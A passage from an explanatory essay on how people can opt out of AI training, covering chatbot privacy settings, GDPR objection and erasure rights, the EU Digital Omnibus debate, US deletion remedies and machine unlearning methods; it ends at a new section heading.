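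Turning off training also doesn't stop people from reading chats. OpenAI's staff and contractors may still look at them to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters, and Google still uses human reviewers for safety. Google says its Gemini settings don't control whether it turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. These settings are therefore less useful to people concerned mainly about privacy than to those who object only to training.

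Meta is the hardest of the six to refuse. *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (Axios, 2024) reports that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out at that time, although users elsewhere could delete chats with Meta AI to keep them out of future training. In November 2025, PolitiFact still answered "No" when addressing whether users could opt out. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* that people who wear Meta's smart glasses can now refuse training on what the glasses record. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, describes a right under Meta's newest terms to object to certain uses, depending on where the user lives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to opt out.

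### What the privacy policies disclose

King and colleagues at Stanford studied 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect the notices a new user would find. They coded the documents by hand, mostly using categories from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

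The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside the chatbot that the company may keep users' interactions to improve its AI models. They also treated "may" as "does" unless a company explicitly ruled a use out. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type, but it means the study measures what companies permit themselves to do, which could be more than they actually do.

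Microsoft and OpenAI offered a clear way to opt out, as did Anthropic under the policy it adopted later that year, but Amazon and Meta did not. The paper is inconsistent about Google, listing it with Meta as having no clear opt-out in the text but as having one in the summary table. Google's current notice explains in detail how to turn training off.

Finding the rules took work even for researchers. King and colleagues needed six documents for OpenAI alone, and for nearly every company they found practices described in secondary pages but not in the main policy. They cite older research showing that people rarely read privacy policies, let alone understand them correctly.

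They also looked for promises to remove personal details before training, and found that only Microsoft described stripping names, addresses and similar identifiers from chats. Even that may not be enough, because a conversation gives more context than a form. If the nurse mentions a man's rare illness, his two daughters and the only hospice in a small town, his neighbours could recognise him without a name. He cannot opt out of the training himself, because the setting is on the nurse's account.

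Four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google's policy was to train on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. An opt-in rule is evidently workable for at least some users, although Google would presumably collect far fewer chats if it applied the rule to adults.

### Anthropic's change of default

Until September 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed training on any consumer's chats only if the user had "explicitly opted in". In August 2025, the company announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that new users would choose a setting when they signed up and existing users would see a pop-up window. The changes were due on 28 September, but the company moved the date to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, existing users had to make a selection to continue using Claude.

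Anthropic's stated reason was that the data would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and help its safety systems detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations. According to King and colleagues, the whole industry is under commercial pressure because developers have already scraped most of the English text they can get and more websites now block their crawlers. If they are right, chatbot conversations become more valuable to developers when website owners succeed in blocking crawlers.

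The new terms also changed how long Anthropic keeps data. The period rose from 30 days to five years for users who allow training, but fell for rated conversations, for which Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* gave a period of ten years in 2024. The new terms applied to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed, so someone who had written to Claude under the opt-in rule could make that conversation available for training by returning to it.

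Anthropic describes the arrangement as a choice, while King and colleagues classify it as training by default. Each description is partly right. A question that people must answer before continuing is harder to miss than a switch in a menu, but if the answer is already filled in, a person in a hurry can agree without considering it. Microsoft also presented an opt-out as a choice. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, it promised to "always ask first", but described an opt-out with at least 15 days' notice before training began.

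### Business accounts

Organisations, unlike individual users, are usually opted out of training by default. OpenAI does not train on conversations from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from software that other companies build on its models, unless the organisation agrees. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its services for workplaces, governments and schools.

Part of the explanation is legal, since Anthropic describes itself as a data processor for its commercial users, meaning it handles personal data on their behalf. Bargaining power probably matters too, because a hospital, for example, has patient records to protect and lawyers to read the contract. King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which paying customers get protection by default, while consumers must ask for it or cannot have it. But paying isn't always enough, because subscribers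 to ChatGPT Plus and Claude Max still have to refuse training themselves.

This difference affects whose conversations a model can learn from. Suppose people hold 1,000 conversations about end-of-life care in a week, 600 on hospital accounts and 400 on personal ones, and a tenth of the personal conversations come from accounts with training turned off. The hospitals' contracts exclude 600 conversations and individual opt-outs exclude 40, so the developer may train on the remaining 360. Relatives asking questions at home would be well represented in those, but there would be hardly any clinicians except those who use personal accounts at work.

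Microsoft justified training on consumer data by citing its "breadth and diversity", giving local expressions as one example. That data excludes what people discuss on accounts their employers provide. Employees don't decide whether those conversations are used for training. If the nurse's hospital agreed to share its data with OpenAI, the hospital's workspace controls could prevent her from changing the setting.

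### How many people refuse

Only the companies can directly count the accounts with training turned off, and their help pages for ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Grok give no number. Anthropic is in the best position to measure how a default affects users' choices, because it could compare the share of users who opted in under the old rule with the share who allowed training under the new one. That comparison would combine the effect of the default with the effect of the pop-up, which also told people that they had a choice.

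Far fewer website owners blocked AI crawlers when they had to switch the block on than when their platform did it by default. The gap may be a different size for chatbots, because people may care more about private conversations than about pages they have published, and a chatbot's settings are easier to reach than a robots.txt file. But chatbot users probably also tend to keep the default, which for most chatbots allows training.

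The name of a switch may also affect how many users turn training off. OpenAI's was once called "Chat History & Training", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*. Its present name, "Improve the model for everyone", leaves out the word "training" and makes refusing sound a little selfish. Google's "Keep Activity" doesn't mention AI, while Microsoft's "Training on conversation activity" is much plainer. A company could measure the effect by showing different names to randomly chosen users and comparing how many opt out.

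### The ChatGPT switch as a test case

The nurse's refusal is meaningful only if she knows about the use, can refuse without giving up too much, achieves her aim and can check the result. ChatGPT's switch best meets the second condition, because she keeps her history and can go on using the chatbot as before. If she turns off Keep Activity in Gemini, future chats no longer appear in her activity and she loses the connection to Google Workspace, which includes her email and files. With ChatGPT, her main sacrifice is that she should stop rating replies, so she loses an easy way to object to a bad one.

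Whether users know about the setting is more doubtful. OpenAI explains the default clearly in its help pages, but a user who never looks at them or at the Data controls menu could leave training on without realising it. Even if she finds the main switch, she might not know that voice conversations have their own. If she uses ChatGPT without signing in, her choice applies only to the browser in which she made it.

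Whether the switch works depends on her aim. If she wants non-use, it covers most of what she types after she uses it, but she has to deal with her old chats separately. For a sensitive question, she can use a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on but may keep for up to 30 days. If she wants non-influence, the switch comes too late for any model that has already learned from her. It does not provide non-exposure.

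She has almost no way to check whether OpenAI follows her setting. The switch shows only what she asked for, and it would look the same if a software fault caused OpenAI to ignore her setting for a month. She can export a copy of her data, but that doesn't show which chats the company trained on. OpenAI says it logs every time its staff access user content, but those are its own records.

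## Objecting and requesting deletion by law

A chatbot's training setting applies only to the account holder, and the company decides what the setting does. In the European Union, people also have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. If the nurse lives in France, she could exercise these rights over her newspaper comment, even though she controls neither the website nor the copyright. The man whose rare illness she described to a chatbot has the same rights, but he can use them only if he finds out about the conversation.

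These rights depend on whether someone can be identified, so they only loosely fit a concern about values. If the nurse wrote an unsigned essay on hospices and nobody could work out who wrote it, the GDPR would not cover it, however much it influenced a model. It would cover a signed opinion. In *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 case about comments by a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, the EU's Court of Justice held that an opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it. On that reasoning, a thumbs-down is the nurse's personal data as long as it can be connected with her, for example because it is stored with her account.

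### Three rights and the legal ground behind them

A company must choose a legal ground for using personal data. For AI training, the choice is usually between consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows a company to use a person's data without asking, as long as the person's interests don't outweigh the company's. The company has to state its ground in its privacy notice, and the ground determines how a person can refuse.

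| Right | When the nurse has it | Does she need a reason? | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing consent, Article 7(3) | The company relies on her consent | No | No |
| Objecting, Article 21 | The company relies on legitimate interest or a public task | Yes, one relating to her particular situation | Yes, if it shows compelling grounds that override hers |
| Erasure, Article 17 | One of the situations listed in the article applies | She must point to one of those situations | Yes, for example to protect free expression |

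Withdrawing consent is the strongest way to refuse, but it applies only to future use of the data. If a company trained a model in March with the nurse's consent and she withdraws it in April, that training remains lawful. To have her data erased, she usually has to use another right first. The company must delete her data if she has withdrawn consent and it has no other legal ground for using the data, or if she has objected and it has no overriding reason to continue. It must also delete data that it no longer needs or has used unlawfully.

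Developers who scrape the web can hardly rely on consent, because a crawler cannot ask the people whose data it collects. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, notes in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that private organisations often rely on legitimate interest instead. Under the guidelines, a company must have a legitimate interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must not override the person's interests or fundamental rights.

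The guidelines, which the board adopted for consultation in July 2026, also suggest that developers consider using synthetic data and exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. A robots.txt rule could therefore help the nurse under data protection law, even if a court rejected it as a copyright reservation.

### A request, step by step

Under the French regulator's guidance, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), the nurse can make a simple written or spoken request, without a lawyer or a special form. She would do well to begin by using her right of access under Article 15 to ask whether the developer has her data, where it came from and who else received it. A developer that scraped her blog should be able to give her the address of each page it scraped, because CNIL requires scrapers to keep those addresses. If it built its dataset from several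 others and can't tell which one contained her posts, it should name them all.

The developer may reply that it can't tell which data is hers. Under Article 11, a company that has no need to identify people doesn't have to keep details that identify them just so they can exercise their rights. CNIL expects this to happen often with training datasets. For instance, a developer that has blurred the faces in a collection of photographs doesn't have to keep the originals in case someone asks it to remove a picture.

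But the developer must be able to show that it cannot identify her, and she can supply more information to help identify her data, such as her blog's address, her forum username, or a copy of a post. CNIL recommends that developers tell people in advance which details would help. The nurse may therefore have to give the developer more data to stop it from using what it already has, including a link between her real name and a username she had kept separate.

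Once the developer has found the nurse's posts, she can object and give her reasons. CNIL's examples of good reasons are compromising photographs and statements someone made online as a child. The nurse might say that her early posts describe families whom people in a small town could recognise. It is less clear that she could succeed by saying she doesn't want her views on dying to influence a chatbot, since many other writers could say the same. Under Article 18, she can also ask the developer to stop using the posts while it considers her objection.

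The developer normally has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex or it has received many requests. If it accepts her objection, it deletes the posts from its dataset and tells everyone it shared them with, unless telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. CNIL recommends that anyone who shares a dataset require its users by contract to make the same deletions. If the developer refuses, it must explain why, and she can complain to CNIL or go to court.

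Deletion is harder once a model has learned from the posts. CNIL accepts that developers generally can't tell which of a model's parameters correspond to a particular person. It recommends that they prompt the model to see what it has memorised about her, and tell her if they can't rule out that it has memorised something. If the GDPR applies to the model and the developer still has the training data, the developer should consider retraining without her posts unless that would be disproportionate. Whether it is disproportionate depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and what harm its disclosure could do. Developers may retrain periodically to handle many requests at once.

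Few developers would retrain a large model to remove one blog, and CNIL's test probably wouldn't require it. An objection is therefore much more effective before training than afterwards. CNIL recommends that developers wait a reasonable time between assembling a dataset and training on it, which would give the nurse time to object if she knew about the dataset. It also recommends that scrapers keep a list of people who object, so that they can avoid collecting those people's data.

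Unlike the training switches, the right of access gives her an answer about her own data that a regulator can examine, though the answer still comes from the developer's records.

### When a model counts as personal data

The nurse has rights over a trained model itself only if the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not contain personal data, because they store relations between fragments of words rather than records about people. The European Data Protection Board declined to adopt this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, published that December, and told regulators to decide case by case.

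According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting that data back out is insignificant for every person concerned. Regulators must consider both deliberate attempts to extract data from the model's parameters and ordinary questions that happen to produce it. They must also consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to document why it thinks its model is anonymous.

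Suppose one of the nurse's posts includes her telephone number, and the model produces the number when someone types the first half of the post. That model isn't anonymous. Suppose instead that the model can't reproduce anything about her or anyone else, but has learned from her posts and thousands of others to speak gently about stopping treatment. It might then be anonymous, in which case she would have no GDPR rights over it. The law can require a developer to deal with facts about her that a model has memorised, but it does not give her a right to keep her posts from influencing the model.

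Under the opinion, a regulator can also order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data concerned. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach doesn't make later use unlawful. A company that adopts someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

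Later rulings have not settled how courts will apply this test to language models. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice also held that data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that cannot identify the people behind it. By analogy, a model might contain personal data for its developer, who also holds the training text, but not for a company that downloads the model and has no realistic way to extract that data. Courts have faced a related question in copyright cases, which did not concern personal data. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce, while the High Court in London held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy.

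### Meta's training on European posts

In 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and offered an objection form that asked for a reason. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed consent. Meta paused the plan that June after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main regulator in the EU, asked it to.

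The company revived the plan in April 2025, with training due to begin on 27 May. It excluded private messages and posts from users under 18, simplified the form, and promised to honour every objection. It thus offered its users more than Article 21 requires.

A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and no equally effective way to do so with less personal data. In weighing that interest against users' interests, the court considered that the posts were already public and that Meta would remove details such as full names, email addresses and telephone numbers. It also considered that users could keep their posts out of the training by objecting or by making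 them private.

The objection form therefore protected the people who filled it in, but it also helped Meta justify training on everyone else's posts. The court considered whether users had a real chance to refuse, which doesn't depend on how many of them did. If Facebook users change default settings as rarely as website owners do, very few will object, and the form can still help justify training on nearly all public posts.

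The form also did little for people who appear in other users' posts. If the nurse objects but her sister doesn't, Meta may still train on the sister's public post about the nurse's work. A patient without a Facebook account can't make a neighbour's post about him private.

The Cologne court made only a provisional assessment because the proceedings were urgent, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on Meta's training. Another German court, in Schleswig, rejected a similar application in August 2025 because it saw no urgency, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful.

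### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the legal ground for AI training in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on data and technology that included a new Article 88c of the GDPR. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the article recognised AI development and operation as a potential legitimate interest, subject to necessity and a balancing test. It also required developers to limit the data they use and be open about it. People would have an unconditional right to object, so the nurse would not have had to give a reason and the developer could not have refused her.

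National governments negotiate such laws in the Council of the EU. In February, the Council's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) recorded that several had reservations about the AI provisions or wanted more discussion. A draft of 15 April dropped Article 88c entirely, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Denmark regretted this, writing in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without the article it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI.

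In September, a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the Council, restored the provision as Article 88bis. Europe's education unions objected in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped the Commission's safeguards, including the right to object and an exclusion for children. Some governments then pressed for a right to object, and the next version included one under Article 21, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October and published it as document ST 14756/2026.

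| Text | Does it name AI training as a legitimate interest? | Right to object |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR in force | No, but companies rely on legitimate interest in practice | Article 21: the person gives a reason, and the company may show overriding grounds |
| Commission's Article 88c, November 2025 | Yes | Unconditional |
| Council draft, April 2026 | No, it rejects Article 88c | Article 21 as it stands |
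| Leaked Article 88bis, September 2026 | Yes | None in the new article, according to ETUCE; Article 21 elsewhere in the GDPR |
| Council's Article 88bis, October 2026 | Yes | Article 21, whatever the legal ground |

The last entry follows Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. If he is right, the Council's text would slightly extend Article 21, which nobody can currently use against a company that relies on a contract, for example. Developers already rely on legitimate interest for scraped text, so the nurse's right to object to that use would stay the same. She would still need a reason, and the developer could still refuse.

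Two other changes would affect her. The Council's exception for AI would not let developers deliberately collect health data and other sensitive information, Cornelißen explains, but such data could remain in training material by accident. A developer that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would give the patients in her old posts some protection without anyone having to object. But the Council also wants to make it simpler for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Developers might try to apply that label when a person sends the same request to twenty companies.

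#### Is Article 88bis a giveaway or a clarification?

noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* (2026) argues that the Council has put AI companies' profits above a fundamental right. Companies could use what people typed into chats or social networks decades ago, and even data about people who have never been their customers. In noyb's view the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, because the article would apply anyway. It also expects American and Chinese companies to benefit most, since few European ones have comparable data or capital.

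Supporters say the change would mainly confirm what companies already do. Legitimate interest is a common but contested legal ground for training, and a developer can spend years building a model before a court decides whether it was allowed to. Irish ministers quoted in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* expect the package to cut compliance costs and encourage innovation. Legal certainty would probably help small developers most, because they can't afford to litigate as Meta did.

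noyb goes too far when it says that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen points out that the balancing test would remain, since it is part of the legitimate interest ground. But ETUCE makes a more careful version of the criticism, which is that naming AI in the law would create a presumption in its favour and tilt the balance in each case. That seems likely. A regulator would find it harder to tell a developer that its interest was too weak if legislators had singled that interest out.

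It is also doubtful how much certainty the new article would bring. In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the think tank CERRE criticized the omnibus for vague drafting, such as the words "where appropriate" and the undefined "operation" of AI, and for leaving member states room to bring back a consent requirement. Barczentewicz, who supports reform, accused the Council in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) of shortening the law while leaving more of its interpretation to regulators. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected because they wanted the GDPR to remain technology-neutral, according to Ströbele Romero.

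The case for certainty doesn't explain why the Council replaced the Commission's unconditional right to object. Legislators could name AI as a legitimate interest and still let people refuse without giving a reason. An unconditional right is also easier to apply than Article 21, because nobody has to judge whether the nurse's reasons are good enough or the developer's grounds compelling. Meta promised to honour all objections and was still able to train its models. Developers might reasonably fear organised mass objections. They might also fear the cost of finding each person's data, but Article 21 doesn't remove that cost.

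Some of the people who would apply the new rules oppose them. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, in which 64 percent opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The survey was small and covered only one industry, whose professional body ran it.

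None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to adopt its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree. Ströbele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as ruling out compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

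### Deletion in the United States

If the nurse lived in California, she would have stronger rights over her chats than over her blog. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them, without giving a reason and regardless of the business's legal ground. But the law covers only businesses above a certain size, has exceptions for some internal uses, and does not treat publicly available information as personal. It therefore mostly doesn't cover a blog post that anyone can read, whereas under the GDPR a person keeps rights over information after it becomes public.

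California law also addresses AI models more directly. Under an amendment in force since January 2025, the legal definition of personal information covers information in AI systems that can output it. The amendment doesn't explain how a business should delete information from such a system.

A separate law, the Delete Act, covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Californians can send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website, and brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026. This is much easier than the European procedure of writing to each of hundreds of companies. A request could keep the nurse's details out of data that a broker later sells to a developer, but it doesn't remove data the developer has already bought.

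The most drastic American remedy is the deletion of models as well as data, and no individual can demand it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required it of several companies. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them. The company also used some of their photos to develop face recognition technology, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete the photos from closed accounts, the facial data derived from users' pictures without their consent, and the models it had built with them.

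The following year the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app Kurbo had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The FTC reasons in such cases that a company should not keep benefiting from data it had no right to use. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it could have continued to sell the algorithms it had trained on them.

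An order of this kind removes the whole model, so it comes closer to non-influence than any individual request the nurse could make. But it depends on proof that the company broke the law. A developer that trained lawfully on her public posts, and told the truth about it, would not face such an order from the FTC on this ground, even if she objected. The orders against Everalbum and WW International also concerned fairly specialised products. Deleting a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude would take it away from millions of people, including many who were happy to contribute, so a regulator would probably look for a narrower remedy first.

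## Removing a person's data from a trained model

Removing one person's contribution from a model, which researchers call machine unlearning, is less drastic than deleting the whole model. The nurse would need it if her refusal came too late, for example if a developer trained on her blog before she had heard of robots.txt. The developer can't simply delete her posts from the parameters, because training on millions of other texts changed the same parameters, and every later change built on the earlier ones.

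A trained model may still contain some of a person's writing almost word for word. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that models memorise a portion of their training data nearly exactly, although most of what a useful model learns is more general. Removing a memorised telephone number is a clear goal, but it is much harder to say what removing a general pattern would involve.

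### The model that never saw her blog

The usual standard for unlearning is a model that the developer trains again from scratch without the person's data. Write D for all the training data and F for the nurse's posts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if its result has the same probability distribution as a retrained model:

Pr[unlearned model is in S] = Pr[model trained on D without F is in S], for every set S of possible models

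The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The software shuffles the data and usually starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Suppose a developer trains many models without the blog, and 70 in 100 lean towards comfort care when someone asks about a dying parent. With the blog, 72 in 100 do, though a single blog would surely have a much smaller effect. Exact unlearning has to bring the 72 down to 70 and match the distribution of models trained without the blog in every other respect.

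Most work on large models settles for an approximation. In one common version, U is the unlearned model, R is the retrained one, and

Pr[U is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R is in S] + δ

must hold for every S, and also with U and R exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0, the share of unlearned models that lean towards comfort care may be anything from about 67 to 73 in 100. The original models, at 72, are already in that range, so on this one measure the developer could meet the standard by doing nothing. A tolerance that looks strict can be wider than one person's entire influence.

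Differential privacy applies a similar inequality during training, before anyone asks for a deletion. The developer adds noise so that no single person's data can change the result by more than a limit set by ε. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* why this doesn't replace unlearning. Guaranteeing that the nurse's posts had no effect would require setting ε to zero for everyone, and then the model couldn't learn anything from its data.

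### Training in separate pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method of exact unlearning that takes less computation than retraining from scratch, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer randomly divides the data into shards, say 20, and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange information, and they answer questions by majority vote. The developer also cuts each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the model before each addition. When the nurse asks for a deletion, only one of the 20 models has trained on her post. The developer restores the copy of that model saved before her slice was added and retrains from there without her post.

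One deletion affects 5 percent of the system. Slicing reduces the work further because, on average, the developer repeats only about two-thirds of the affected shard's training.

Sharding saves much less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. With 20 shards, 60 random deletions handled together would require the developer to retrain 95.4 percent of the shards on average, since the probability that all 60 miss a given shard is 0.95^60, or 0.046. Handling the requests one by one, without slicing, would take as much computation as three complete training runs. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard. With 1,000 shards, the developer would have to retrain only about 6 percent of them for 60 deletions, but each model would learn from a thousandth of the data.

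That loss of data lowers accuracy more on difficult tasks. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced this drop to about two points, but deletion would then not cover that other data.

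Removing data from language models is even harder. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls SISA's overhead prohibitive at their scale. SISA also has to be in place before training starts. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Meta's large model Llama 3 405B, which nobody can now convert to such a method because Meta didn't train it that way.

### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that keeps a single ordinary model and records its training in enough detail to repeat it. The model trains on small batches of text. For each batch, the system saves a 32-byte record of the random seed, the size of the adjustment and a few other settings. It also keeps a separate list of the order in which the texts were used and occasionally saves a full copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

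To delete some texts, the system finds the first batch that contained any of them and loads a checkpoint saved before that batch. It then repeats the rest of the run in the original order, replacing each deleted text with a dummy text that has no effect on the training.

In the largest test, X further trained Pythia 2.8B, an existing open model, and then removed a random 5 percent of the new training texts. The replay matched a separate run without those texts bit for bit on all 2,775,208,960 parameters. It also matched on two smaller models, including one that had learned 4,000 questions and answers, of which X removed 400. An exact match is a stronger result than matching a distribution, but it applies to one way of leaving the texts out, which leaves gaps where they were. When X instead closed the gaps, a smaller model ended up with different parameters, so "the model without the nurse's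 posts" can mean more than one model.

The records took up about 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The replay took almost as long as the original run, at 3,136 seconds against 3,183. If m deleted texts are scattered at random through a run, they divide it into m + 1 stretches of equal average length. The first deleted text therefore comes after about 1/(m + 1) of the run, and the system has to repeat the remaining m/(m + 1). That is 50 percent of the run for one text and 95.2 percent for 20. Removing a blog with 200 posts would mean repeating 99.5 percent, which saves almost no time over retraining from scratch.

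Removing a text takes less retraining if the text arrived late in training. For one deletion of data from the later part of a run, X had to repeat only 41 percent of the steps. A developer might therefore train last on the data most likely to attract deletion requests, though this order may also change how that data affects the finished model.

All of X's tests used a single graphics processor and added training to existing models. Companies train their largest models on many processors at once, which makes the order of calculations harder to reproduce. The list of texts can also be a privacy problem, because if its labels identify people, the developer would have to keep a record of the nurse to show that it had removed her data.

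### Pushing a model away from a text

A developer without such records can still alter the finished model, most simply by gradient ascent. If the model gives a passage from the blog probability p, its loss on that passage is −ln p. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss, while gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it, which makes the passage less probable. The loss has no maximum at which to stop, because −ln p rises without limit as p approaches zero.

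Negative preference optimisation, which Ruiqi Zhang and others proposed in 2024, adds a brake. It treats the passage as the rejected answer in a comparison that has no preferred answer, and minimises

(2/β) · ln[1 + (p/p₀)^β]

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the passage and β is a setting that controls the brake. At first p equals p₀, and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. If β is 0.1, the push drops to about 2 percent of its initial strength once the passage is 10^20 times less probable. In a passage of 300 tokens, that happens when each token becomes about 14 percent less likely. Developers often combine either technique with ordinary training on the remaining data, so that the model doesn't get worse at everything else.

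Both techniques make the model less likely to produce the passage by adding new changes, without undoing those the passage originally caused. Yoon and colleagues therefore class the techniques as suppression and want to reserve "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model.

In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tested gradient ascent on image classifiers by comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. When they removed just ten random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but a developer would need to know the right settings and when to stop. For another group of images, which made up 0.2 percent of the data, alternating ascent with ordinary training on the remaining data worked in some runs and took about a quarter of the computation of retraining.

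They also show why the approach can go wrong in principle. If a developer deletes examples at random, a retrained model should do about as well on them as on any new examples. With 1,000 deleted examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is below 1.4 percent by their formula. Making a model bad at the deleted examples therefore moves it away from the retrained model it is supposed to match. In a simplified mathematical case, the altered model ended up further from the retrained one than the original had been. The nurse's posts aren't a random sample, but similar reasoning applies. A model that had never seen her blog would still write competently about hospice care, so making a model bad at the subject doesn't reproduce the effect of leaving her blog out.

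### Data, inferences and outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for goals that need different methods. A developer can remove particular texts from a dataset and retrain the model, or try to stop the model from producing certain outputs. A third target is what they call latent information, the patterns a model has picked up from many texts.

| What the nurse wants gone | What a developer can do | What may remain |
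|---|---|---|
| Her posts | Retrain without them, or replay the run if it kept the records | Whatever the model learns from similar texts |
| What the model inferred from her posts | Try to decide which other texts carry the same information, and remove those too | Anything it missed, while useful material may disappear |
| Answers that reveal something about her | Train the model to avoid them, or filter its output | The information itself, inside the model |

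The second row is the hardest because an idea has no clear boundary in a dataset. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man, pictures of people in Spider-Man costumes remain. If it also deletes pictures of spiders, comic books, and everything red and blue, it loses much that it meant to keep. Bogen and colleagues describe an image model that could draw Mickey Mouse even though the only pictures of him in its training data were in people's personal photographs.

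Inference causes a similar problem for privacy. Suppose the developer retrains without the conversation in which the nurse described the man with the rare illness. If someone then types in his age, his town and a few symptoms, the model may still infer his diagnosis from what it learned about other patients. Retraining removes the conversation's influence on the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't reveal his illness.

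Suppression has the opposite weakness, since the information can remain inside a model that no longer reveals it. A filter outside the model has to detect what it should block, so the developer might have to keep the nurse's telephone number to hide it. These methods also tend to affect other material unintentionally.

*SoK* (2025), another survey, likewise separates methods meant to remove information from methods meant to suppress it. Yoon and colleagues cite Bogen and colleagues and reply to several objections a developer might raise. One is that a model which never reveals a piece of information has, for practical purposes, forgotten it. They accept that suppression is often enough when the only worry is disclosure. It might be enough for the man with the rare illness, as long as it keeps working. It doesn't help the nurse if she objects to her writing shaping how a chatbot talks about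 death, because her writing can still do that even if the chatbot never quotes her.

Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues answer that the cost doesn't change what deletion means, and that developers should say openly when they are promising something weaker. This seems right for people deciding whether to accept the promise, because someone who hears that a company has "unlearned" her data will naturally assume that the data no longer affects the model.

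### Testing a deletion

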